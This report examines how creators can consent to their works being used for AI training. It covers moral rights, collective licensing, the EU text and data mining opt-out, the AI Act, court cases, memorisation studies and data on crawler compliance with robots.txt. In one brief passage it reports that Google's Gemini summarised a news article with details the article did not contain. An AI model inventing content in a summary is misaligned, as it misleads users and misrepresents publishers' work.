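# Moral rights, collective licensing and consent to the use of creative works in AI training

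## What counts as a creator's consent to AI training?

Developers train generative AI models on very large collections of existing works. Copyright protects many of those works, and developers gathered most of them without asking their creators. Courts and legislators in many countries are now working out when a developer needs permission and who has the right to give it.

Moral rights and collective licensing, both much older than AI, offer partial models of consent. Moral rights protect an author's personal tie to a work, mainly through the right to be named and the right to object to harmful changes. Collecting societies license the works of many rightholders together and share out the fees, as they have done for composers whose music is performed in public since the nineteenth century. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive instead lets developers copy works for automated analysis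 unless the rightholder has opted out, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs.

Creators have demanded payment and credit as well as consent. *The Law and Ethics of AI Creativity* (Sun, 2024) traces the protest to December 2022, when artists started a "No to AI Art" movement on social media, complaining that AI companies had used their images without consent, payment or credit. More than 15,000 writers later endorsed an open letter demanding all three.

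A hypothetical example helps show how the legal answers differ. An illustrator posts drawings on a portfolio website, has sold the rights in one picture book to a publisher, does not belong to a collecting society, and has never heard of the rules that follow.

### How training copies a work

Developers first collect material, either by running automated programs that download web pages, images and video subtitles or by taking a collection that somebody else has assembled. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds over 250 billion pages from 17 years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) warns that "publicly available", a phrase developers often use, may mean only that a file is on the internet. The Pile, a widely used dataset, included Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

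Developers then store the works and prepare them for training. Software discards duplicates and poor files, converts formats and removes text of little training value, such as menu buttons, and sometimes the author's name. The Pile's developers removed copyright information from medical abstracts, and Meta told an American court that removing such information along with other repetitive text was standard in the industry. These steps create further copies, and deleting them later does not legally undo the copying.

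Training makes further copies, as the developer loads the dataset onto fast storage and feeds works to the model in batches. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software measures how far the model's output is from each training example and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The result is a file of weights, which may or may not retain a particular work closely enough to reproduce it. When someone uses the model, the output may resemble a work from the training data.

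Developers copy every work in the dataset during collection and training, but only some works remain as copies in the weights or reappear in outputs. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, building a dataset from protected works clearly involves the right to make copies, whereas copying the weights does so only if the model has retained substantial protected expression. A licence or a legal exception can still make any of this lawful. American developers rely mainly on fair use, a defence that courts weigh case by case.

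More than one company may also train the same model. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Nvidia and Perplexity trained them further to make their own products. A creator who consents to "training" has not specified whose model she means or who may copy it.

### What a model retains

Memorisation occurs when a model retains training works in a form that allows somebody to reproduce them closely. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are only strings of numbers reflecting statistical relationships. News publishers replied that models sometimes produce near-identical text, whatever the technical process.

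Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested the matter book by book, with 200 titles from Books3 and 14 models that anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and cut out a passage of 100 tokens at every step (a token is a word or part of one). They supplied the model with the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That figure is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given everything before it:

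p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Because the terms multiply, p shrinks fast. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would still reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand attempts.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Cooper and colleagues prompted it with the first few words of the Harry Potter novel's opening chapter, and it generated a near-perfect copy of the book. The results undercut both the claim that models never contain copies and the inference that a model must contain a book because the book was in its training data.

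Estimates of how much text a model has memorised depend heavily on what counts as a match. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models given extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but it counted runs as short as five words, which may be ordinary English phrases. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine, but rejects the 85–90% figure. Cooper also distinguishes memorisation from market substitution, which depends on whether a copy is complete and close enough that someone might use it instead of buying the original.

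Image models also memorise. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, show mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that a model which fits one captioned training image closely enough will very probably reproduce it from the caption. The Copyright Office cites a real example where the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced an almost identical copy of a portrait from the training data. Duplicates appear to raise the risk, so a model is more likely to have memorised one of the illustrator's drawings that fans reposted on hundreds of sites than one she posted once.

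### Retrieval is a separate use

Many AI products also look up information. If a user asks who won a television award last year, a chatbot can send a query to a search engine, copy the text of the top results into its prompt and answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The system may fetch pages live or use copies from a database the developer built in advance.

Retrieval also involves copying, but it happens when a user asks a question and doesn't change the model's weights. If the illustrator takes her website down, a live search can no longer fetch it, but a model already trained on it stays the same. Permission for one use therefore does not imply permission for the other. News publishers worry especially about retrieval because their readers may settle for the chatbot's summary.

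### The author and the rightholder

Copyright contains two groups of rights, economic and moral. Authors routinely sell or license their economic rights, such as the rights to copy a work, perform it or put it online. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the author keeps the moral rights of attribution and integrity even after transferring the economic rights.

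The author and the rightholder are often different people. A novelist may have assigned the economic rights to a publisher, and a singer to a record label. After the author's death, heirs hold these rights. The split is as old as modern copyright. De la Vega (2026) notes in *Copyright and AI training* that in the statute of 1710 the British Parliament complained of printers who published books without the consent of "the authors or proprietors".

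The rightholder for the illustrator's picture book is her publisher. If the contract transferred all economic rights, the publisher may be able to license the book for training without telling her, and a developer who bought that licence could truthfully report that the rightholder had agreed. She might also be happy to see the book in a training set but have no power to allow it. Much depends on the wording of the contract, and many contracts predate generative AI. She is both author and rightholder of the drawings on her website, which she never sold.

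The distinction affects how to read claims of "consented" or "ethical" training data. Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies AI models, describes its approach as consent-based and requires that a model use no copyrighted work without a licence. A licence shows that whoever controls the economic rights agreed, but not necessarily that the creator did.

### What happens when the creator stays silent

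Most creators will never write to an AI company or fill in a form, so a scheme's default matters more than almost any of its other features. The table shows what happens to the drawings on the illustrator's website under five possible schemes if the illustrator does nothing.

| Arrangement | Effect of her silence | Can she refuse? | Does money reach her if she does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opt-in | No permission | Yes, by doing nothing | No |
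| Voluntary collective licence | No permission | Yes, by not joining | No |
| Extended collective licence | Permission | Yes, by opting out | Yes, if the society finds her |
| Opt-out | Permission | Yes, by reserving her rights | No |
| Payment without a right to refuse | Permission | No | Yes, if the paying body finds her |

Individual opt-in is copyright's ordinary rule, so a developer who wants to copy the illustrator's drawings has to ask her. Britain is close to this position today, since it has no broad exception for commercial training. The objections to opt-in are practical. The venture capital firm a16z told the US Copyright Office that paying each rightholder more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Meta added that the owners of casual online writing are impossible to find. The Authors Guild answered that companies that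 spend billions on computing power can pay for writing as well. Finding rightholders is difficult, though. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than one in a thousand entries in LAION-5B, a huge public index of online images, include any licence information. A developer who found the illustrator's work there would probably see nothing to indicate whom to ask.

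Under a voluntary collective licence, creators join a society that grants developers one licence for all its members' works, much like the blanket licences that broadcasters buy for music. The U.S. Copyright Office sees considerable promise in this approach because it could replace thousands or even millions of separate deals. The licence does not cover creators who have not joined, so a developer that copies a non-member illustrator's drawings must ask her permission or rely on an exception.

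An extended collective licence closes that gap by law. Once a society has shown that it represents a substantial number of creators in a field, the licence it negotiates also covers creators who never joined, unless they opt out. If the illustrator doesn't opt out, the law treats her silence as consent, but the society should be holding money for her.

Under a pure opt-out, the rule in Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, a creator who says nothing is treated as consenting and is owed nothing. The U.S. Copyright Office considers requiring owners to opt out inconsistent with the basic principle that uses within their rights require consent. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, defended opt-outs on the grounds that they let a broader range of developers build AI. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, argued that allowing use by default makes for a more open creative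 culture.

Under a statutory remuneration right, the law permits the use and gives the creator a claim to payment but no right to refuse. The compulsory licence in American law is similar, and music publishers oppose one for AI because it would take away their choice of business partners. European law already distinguishes the right to forbid a use from the right to be paid for it. De la Vega points to a May 2026 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that member states may not replace press publishers' right to prohibit online uses of their articles with a mere right to compensation. The case was not about AI training, so it gives only indirect guidance on that question.

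Some laws give creators neither a veto nor payment. Japan's broad exception covers commercial data mining, and an American developer that wins on fair use owes the creator nothing for that use.

### Consent, credit and compensation

Some of the three demands in the writers' letter, consent, credit and compensation, can be met without the others. A remuneration right provides compensation without requiring consent. Much of Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons licence that allows free copying if the user names the source, so it gives consent and requires credit but not compensation. The illustrator could also let a university train on her drawings without payment or credit.

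None of the five arrangements secures credit unless the licence or the law requires it, and developers who strip names while preparing training data make credit harder to give later. Sun argues that attribution should guide AI companies whether or not their copying is legal, and that developers should build ways to recognise the authors whose works went into a model. Payment cannot replace credit, because an illustrator early in her career may care more about her name, which brings commissions, than about a few euros from a fund.

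### What makes a yes valid

Medical ethics and data protection law set fairly demanding conditions for consent. The person needs to know what she is agreeing to, have a real alternative, and be able to change her mind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation follows this pattern for personal data and does not treat silence as consent. Copyright law is less demanding, since a rightholder's licence is generally enough even if the author knew nothing about it.

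The stricter standard is hard to meet, partly because developers often keep their training data confidential, and the illustrator cannot agree to a use she has no way of discovering. She may also lack a real alternative. If her income depends on a stock-image agency that makes AI licensing a condition of membership, her signature is weak evidence of what she wants.

Withdrawing consent is even harder. De la Vega shows that AI companies' terms for their own users vary widely. Anthropic lets users of Claude choose whether their data may be used to improve new models and change that choice at any time, while Midjourney, an image generator, takes a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence over whatever users put in. These terms cover only material that users supply themselves, so they do not help someone whose website a crawler has copied. For now, even a generous right to withdraw mainly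 affects future models and gives a creator little control over models already trained on her work. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, told the Copyright Office that it knew of no technology able to remove whole works at scale from a trained model, though some might be on the way.

The silent illustrator has not consented in this fuller sense under an opt-out or compulsory payment scheme, but her permission is not legally required because an exception replaces it. International treaties limit such exceptions through the three-step test, which requires that an exception be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Whether an exception for AI training passes depends largely on whether selling licences to developers already counts as normal exploitation. That market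 is young, and the U.S. Copyright Office suspects that legal uncertainty distorts it, with some developers buying licences to be safe and others holding back because they expect fair use to cover them.

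## How does the EU opt-out for training data work in law?

The opt-out comes from EU copyright law. Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the CDSM Directive, contains the text and data mining (TDM) exception and lets rightholders reserve their works from it. The AI Act of 2024 did not change that right, but it requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to respect it.

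A directive does not bind companies directly, so each member state has to write it into national law. Germany put Article 4 into section 44b of its Copyright Act, and most of the judgments so far come from German courts applying that section.

The directive has another mining exception, Article 3, for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out of it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the legislators expected such research to do rightholders little or no harm and so saw no need to compensate them. Article 4 entered the text late, on a Dutch proposal, and anyone may use it for any purpose, including profit.

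### What Article 4 permits

Article 4 of the directive permits "reproductions and extractions", meaning copies of works and of data from databases. It limits the general right to copy and rights in databases, software and press publications, but not the right to make works available to the public. A developer may therefore copy the illustrator's drawings to analyse them, but Article 4 does not allow it to post the collection online or show her drawings to a chatbot's users.

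The copying has to serve text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information such as patterns and correlations. Training seems to fit, because the software analyses works and adjusts the model's weights to match regularities in them. Some lawyers disagree. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on an intellectual property blog, argues that no exception covers all AI training. It says an exception wide enough for both a tool that helps doctors with diagnoses and a service whose songs compete with songs by people would go beyond the "special cases" that the three-step test allows. A guest post, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, answers that collecting lawfully accessible works and copying them to develop a statistical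 algorithm falls within the definition, and that the three-step test must be applied case by case.

The AI Act supports the wider reading, under which Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers AI training. It requires developers to respect Article 4 reservations when building models, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

A developer also needs lawful access to the work. Under Recital 14 of the directive, this includes access through subscriptions, open-access licences and anything freely available online, so the illustrator's open website qualifies. The directive does not address cases where somebody else has posted her work without permission. A company that downloads a pirated collection such as Books3 would struggle to claim lawful access, but a company crawling the web cannot easily tell whether a fan had permission to repost a drawing.

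Article 4 lets developers keep their copies for as long as text and data mining requires. A company that trains a new model every few months can therefore argue that it always needs its archive. Article 4 also does not specify whether developers must delete copies they made before the rightholder opted out.

Finally, the exception applies only if rightholders have not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". Under recital 18, they can reserve online content only by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. For other works, a contract can be enough, as can a public declaration such as a notice printed in the illustrator's picture book. Her publisher, as the rightholder, decides whether to print that notice.

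Software reads metadata easily. Terms and conditions are usually ordinary prose, and judges have disagreed about whether that counts as machine-readable.

### Reservations in plain language

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a public index of online images. The Hamburg non-profit LAION had built the index by downloading each picture, using software to check whether it matched its text description, and recording the link and description if it did. In 2021, LAION downloaded a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock-image agency's website. The agency's terms of use barred automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

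The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It held that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, which no reservation can override. LAION gave its dataset away for free, and the court treated building it as a step towards research even though companies also used it. The judges did not have to decide whether terms of use in plain English are machine-readable, but said they might well be. They reasoned that developers are expected under the AI Act to use state-of-the-art technology to find reservations, and that current AI can understand such terms.

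The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, but it disagreed with the lower court about the terms of use. It held that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the one for research. A reservation must take a form that software can detect and act on automatically, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could do this reliably with ordinary prose. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

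Under the appeal court's reasoning, a plain-language opt-out in terms of use that had no legal effect in 2021 could have one today, because language models can now read such terms easily. Rightholders who want certainty still have reason to use a format made for machines. The case is a limited precedent for AI companies because LAION assembled a dataset and did not train a model on the photograph.

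The usual machine format is robots.txt, a file on a website that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. An opt-out in this format can also fail in court. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court held that Dutch news publishers, including DPG Media, had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company, because their robots.txt files excluded only particular AI bots by name. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, a law firm's survey of such cases, lists metadata and website terms among the ways to reserve rights, in line with the recital. Whether the illustrator has opted out could therefore depend on the wording of a file that most artists have never opened.

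### Memorised works

A developer can comply with every condition of Article 4 when collecting works and still infringe copyright if the finished model has memorised them. The Munich Regional Court reached this conclusion at first instance on 11 November 2025, in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers.

The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA showed that ChatGPT produced the lyrics, in whole or in large part, in reply to simple requests. OpenAI answered that its models store no texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

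The court found that the outputs matched the original lyrics too closely and at too great a length to be a coincidence, and concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics. Although the lyrics were spread across many parameters as probabilities, the court still treated them as copies, because EU law protects authors against copying "by any means and in any form" and anyone could make the lyrics perceptible by prompting the model.

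The judges held that the TDM exception did not cover those copies, whether or not GEMA had reserved its members' rights. They accepted that the exception covers the copying needed to assemble and convert a training set, since that prepares an analysis. But in their view, a lyric memorised in the weights serves no further analysis, preserves the work itself and harms the author's interest in exploiting it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the prompts were so simple that the model, rather than the user, determined the content. It rejected a separate claim that garbled versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights.

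Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, a commentary by a European digital policy group, notes that the court confirmed that Article 4 applies to training but said almost nothing about how rightholders should express an opt-out. It also objects that some of GEMA's evidence was slight, including a fragment of only fifteen words, and calls for a threshold below which copying is too minor to matter. Fifteen words is less than half the roughly 37 that Cooper gives as the usual minimum for detecting memorisation. But researchers use that minimum to rule out chance matches, whereas copyright protection depends on whether a passage reflects its author's own creative choices, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that eleven words may be enough for that.

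Lawyers disagree about the central holding too. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* treats memorisation as an unintended error in a lawful process, and suggests that copyright's allowance for incidental inclusion of a work could excuse it. A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs, whereas GEMA had to show that the lyrics were in the model. Evidence about memorisation, which varies from work to work, may therefore matter more than any general theory of what a model is.

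GEMA also sued the American song-generation company Suno in the Munich court, complaining that its software produced songs close to hits such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The dispute extends the argument from lyrics to melodies, where a judge has to assess how alike two pieces of music are rather than just compare words.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice has the final word on what Article 4 means. Its first case on generative AI arose from an article by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free website about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. The article, published in July 2023, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise it. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a pool 25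 metres long and the worries of critics, neither of which was in the article.

Like Company sued in a Budapest court, claiming that Google had used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Like Company relied on the separate right that Article 15 of the CDSM Directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. The court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The hearing there lasted six hours, according to European IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026).

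Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). By early November they had begun deliberating but had not set a date for the judgment.

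Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed training, but warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that he would sometimes give "a provisional view only" on these hypothetical matters.

Szpunar's provisional view favours developers. Training involves reproducing works, so developers need permission or an exception, but the text and data mining exception generally applies. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out two limits. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or get around technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable reservations of rights. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid reservation,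 along with Google-Extended, a setting through which website owners can refuse AI training by Google. He would also accept a reservation in terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Like the Hamburg appeal court, he makes the validity of a reservation depend on what software can do.

Szpunar also concluded that the three-step test does not require a narrower exception. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the market claims on which the opinion rests. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. Both points seem to help rightholders, who can argue that an exception displacing real sales conflicts with the normal exploitation of their works. But he also observes that copyright does not protect against competition as such, that licensing works one by one would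 involve considerable transaction costs, and that a tariff can work better than individual deals where those costs are high.

Defenders of the exception often argue that the opt-out removes any conflict with the licensing market, because rightholders can reserve their rights and sell licences. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* calls this a fallacy. Individual authors face technical burdens that large publishers can absorb, and a reservation does not affect works already in training sets. The defence is more persuasive for a newspaper group with its own engineers than for an illustrator who has never heard of the opt-out.

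Schrepel's main complaint is that the opinion gives too little evidence for its claims about the market. By his count, 34 of its 239 points make such claims, and 18 of those cite no source. He does not say the claims are false, and he considers several of them standard. The judges may still want firmer support before they decide how much harm the exception can cause to rightholders.

Szpunar gave more definite advice on retrieval. He considers it an online use of the article, which can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test.

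Google also argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly consent to this use. Szpunar disagreed, because the same Google bots collect pages for search and for the chatbot, and a publisher that blocks them risks disappearing from search results. Schrepel uses this observation to dispute another part of the opinion, where Szpunar writes that publishers hold "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their news. Schrepel replies that a publisher loses many of its readers without Google's search traffic, while a chatbot can replace one publisher with another. If the Court follows Szpunar, leaving a page open will not count as consent to retrieval, but the exception will still generally permit training on it unless the rightholder has opted out.

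### What the AI Act adds

A rightholder who has opted out still needs to know whether developers comply. For this, Szpunar cites the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. Article 53(1)(d) requires the public summary of training content. Under the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, open-source models are exempt from some of the article's duties, but not from these two. According to Recital 105, once a rightholder has validly reserved her rights, a provider needs her authorisation to mine her works.

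The difference between the two laws is clearest when a company trains abroad. Suppose the illustrator opts out, and an American developer then copies her drawings in California and sells its model in Germany. European copyright law generally governs only copying in Europe, so her claim over the copying itself depends on American law and the fair use defence. Getty faced the same problem in its London case, where it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

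Recital 106 of the AI Act is meant to close this gap. Every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty, wherever the training took place, as W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* also explains. This is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker rules elsewhere. The EU can set conditions for products sold on its market even when they are made abroad, as it does for cars and toys.

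The obligation's territorial reach is less certain. A recital helps interpret a law but cannot impose a duty by itself, and the article requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright". A developer could argue that copying in California is not a breach because Union law does not apply there. The counterargument is that the article specifically mentions reservations under Article 4, and that the duty would lose much of its purpose if companies could avoid it by renting computers outside the EU. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

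The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under *Recital 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the office should monitor whether providers have met their obligations on the copyright policy and the summary, but it is not expected to check training data work by work. The illustrator would therefore still have to sue under copyright law for the use of her drawings, and the AI Act gives her no share of any fine.

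Providers have had to comply with the copyright duties since 2 August 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025), but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not postpone these duties, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. myctrl.tools' *General-Purpose AI Model Obligations* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest technology companies, 3% would be billions of euros.

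The training summary is less detailed than many creators hoped. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, providers describe their main sources, including public datasets, licensed collections, crawled websites and user data. For crawled material, they name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may name fewer. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site but not the illustrator's portfolio of a few dozen images, even if a crawler had copied all of it.

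### The Code of Practice and the missing list

Article 53 does not specify which formats a provider has to recognise. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

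The copyright chapter contains five measures. Signatories write and maintain a copyright policy. When they crawl the web, they do not bypass paywalls or other effective technical barriers, and they exclude sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers. Measure 1.3 covers rights reservations. The last two measures require safeguards against infringing outputs and a contact point for rightholders' complaints.

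Under Measure 1.3, signatories' crawlers must read and follow robots.txt. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* describes signatories' commitment to respect other machine-readable protocols adopted by European or international standards bodies. The commitment also covers protocols that are technically workable and widely used by rightholders. The measure applies to crawling by signatories and by others on their behalf. It does not set out how a company should check a dataset that someone else assembled years ago, such as LAION-5B or Books3, which many developers obtained ready-made.

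The open-ended reference to other protocols caused difficulty because there are so many. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* lists the TDM Reservation Protocol and TDM·AI, both designed for Article 4, and broader schemes such as C2PA and IPTC PLUS, each with its own vocabulary. Some attach a reservation to a website and others to an individual file. A developer might support only one, and a photographer has no easy way of knowing which.

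In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation asking rightholders, AI companies and standards bodies which opt-out protocols were technically feasible and widely used. After an extension, it closed on 23 January 2026. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, workshops would then seek general agreement on a list of protocols, which the Commission would publish and review at least every two years. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* adds that the Commission would expect providers outside the Code to respect the listed protocols too.

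The process moved slowly. The Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary report about a week later. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026), a notice from a picture agency association that took part, describes the report as a step in a continuing discussion and announces no agreed list. In November, Szpunar still described common standards as forthcoming. Cornelißen reports that by then OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had said they would respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, though the signal does not cover retrieval. The Commission has also commissioned a study of a central opt-out registry.

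For now, robots.txt is the safest choice for the illustrator, because the Code names it and Szpunar accepts it. She may have to find out whether her portfolio host lets her edit the file. If the host does not, she can put a reservation in her terms of use or in the metadata of each drawing, but she cannot be sure that a crawler will read it or that a court will consider it appropriate.

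## Do opt-outs give creators control in practice?

An opt-out works only if the rightholder knows that she can reserve her rights, whoever runs the website publishes the reservation in a form software can read, and the company behind the crawler looks for it and obeys it. Researchers have measured all of these steps, and each fails often enough to matter.

### How a reservation reaches a crawler

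A crawler that follows the rules first requests a site's robots.txt file, which names crawlers and lists the addresses each should not fetch. To keep out GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, a site owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and then "Disallow: /", where the slash stands for the whole site. She needs an entry for every AI crawler she knows of, because a rule against all crawlers would also shut out search engines.

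Other signals describe uses instead of naming crawlers. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals, which are lines in robots.txt such as "ai-train=no". The TDM Reservation Protocol puts a reservation in a separate file, in a page's code or in the header that a server sends with the page. For photographs, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, helped create a "Data Mining" field inside the image file. Site owners can also write a reservation into their terms of service, and rightholders can enter one in a registry for developers to consult.

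IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* divides opt-out signals into location-based ones, which cover everything on a website, and unit-based ones, which apply to a particular work. Suppose a photographer publishes a picture on her own site, blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt and fills in the Data Mining field in the picture's metadata. If someone then copies the picture to a forum that admits every crawler, her robots.txt has no effect there, because a crawler visiting the forum reads the forum's robots.txt.

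The opt-out field in the image's metadata survives if the enthusiast uploaded the original file and the forum left the metadata alone. A screenshot would not carry it, and many platforms strip metadata when they compress uploads. The photographer can't fix this because she doesn't control the forum. Even a link to her site can fail to carry her opt-out, since page redirects sometimes drop a stated preference, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out.

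### How many sites and artists opt out

For *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), Lawenda crawled 3.4 million reachable websites under the German, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian domains in October 2026, looking for AI-specific reservations in robots.txt, page metadata and a few other standard files. The share of sites with one ranged from 0.70% for Germany to 3.82% for the Czech Republic. Lawenda also checked a separate sample of about 40,000 sites with a terms or legal page and found that reservations written only in such pages would add very little to the total.

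These figures are probably too low. Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. When he also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Popular sites opt out far more often, including 31.3% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular. Earlier studies found higher rates because they looked mainly at well-known sites. By the end of 2023, for instance, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers.

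Lawenda also asked who had set each signal. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from the default settings of platforms and hosting companies, almost all from Shoptet, a service for building online shops. Its opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, which suggests the company changed the setting for everyone at once. Shop owners can change it back, but about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carry the line. Where owners have to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a company's sites have one. After Lawenda removed trivial differences between files, fewer than one site in 200 had an opt-out file of its own.

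*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Site owners in general may not care about AI training, but over 97% of these artists wanted a way to block AI crawlers. Yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Among the 38 who knew of it and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over the file. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and 83% of the respondents had already taken some step against AI, so artists in general may know even less. However, more than half of the respondents lived in North America, and Europeans may be more familiar with opt-outs because of the AI Act.

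Liu and colleagues then examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered a simple button, but only 17% of the artists using Squarespace had pressed it. Lawenda found the same option in use on 0.19% of live Squarespace sites in the five countries he studied. The samples differ in place and date, but the gap suggests that artists are much more willing than other site owners to opt out when the tool is easy to use.

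### Which crawlers obey

Robots.txt is a request and does not block anything. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy university website by replacing its robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version. The last version barred all but eight bots, most of them from search engines. The researchers then calculated what share of each bot's requests went to robots.txt itself, the only file a barred bot was still allowed to open. Liu and colleagues set up two small websites with bans on bots and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025.

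| Crawler | Company | Requests that complied with a full ban (Kim and colleagues) | Obeyed the ban (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | Yes |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | Yes |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20.2% | Did not visit |
| Applebot | Apple | 4.3% | Yes |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 2.8% | No |

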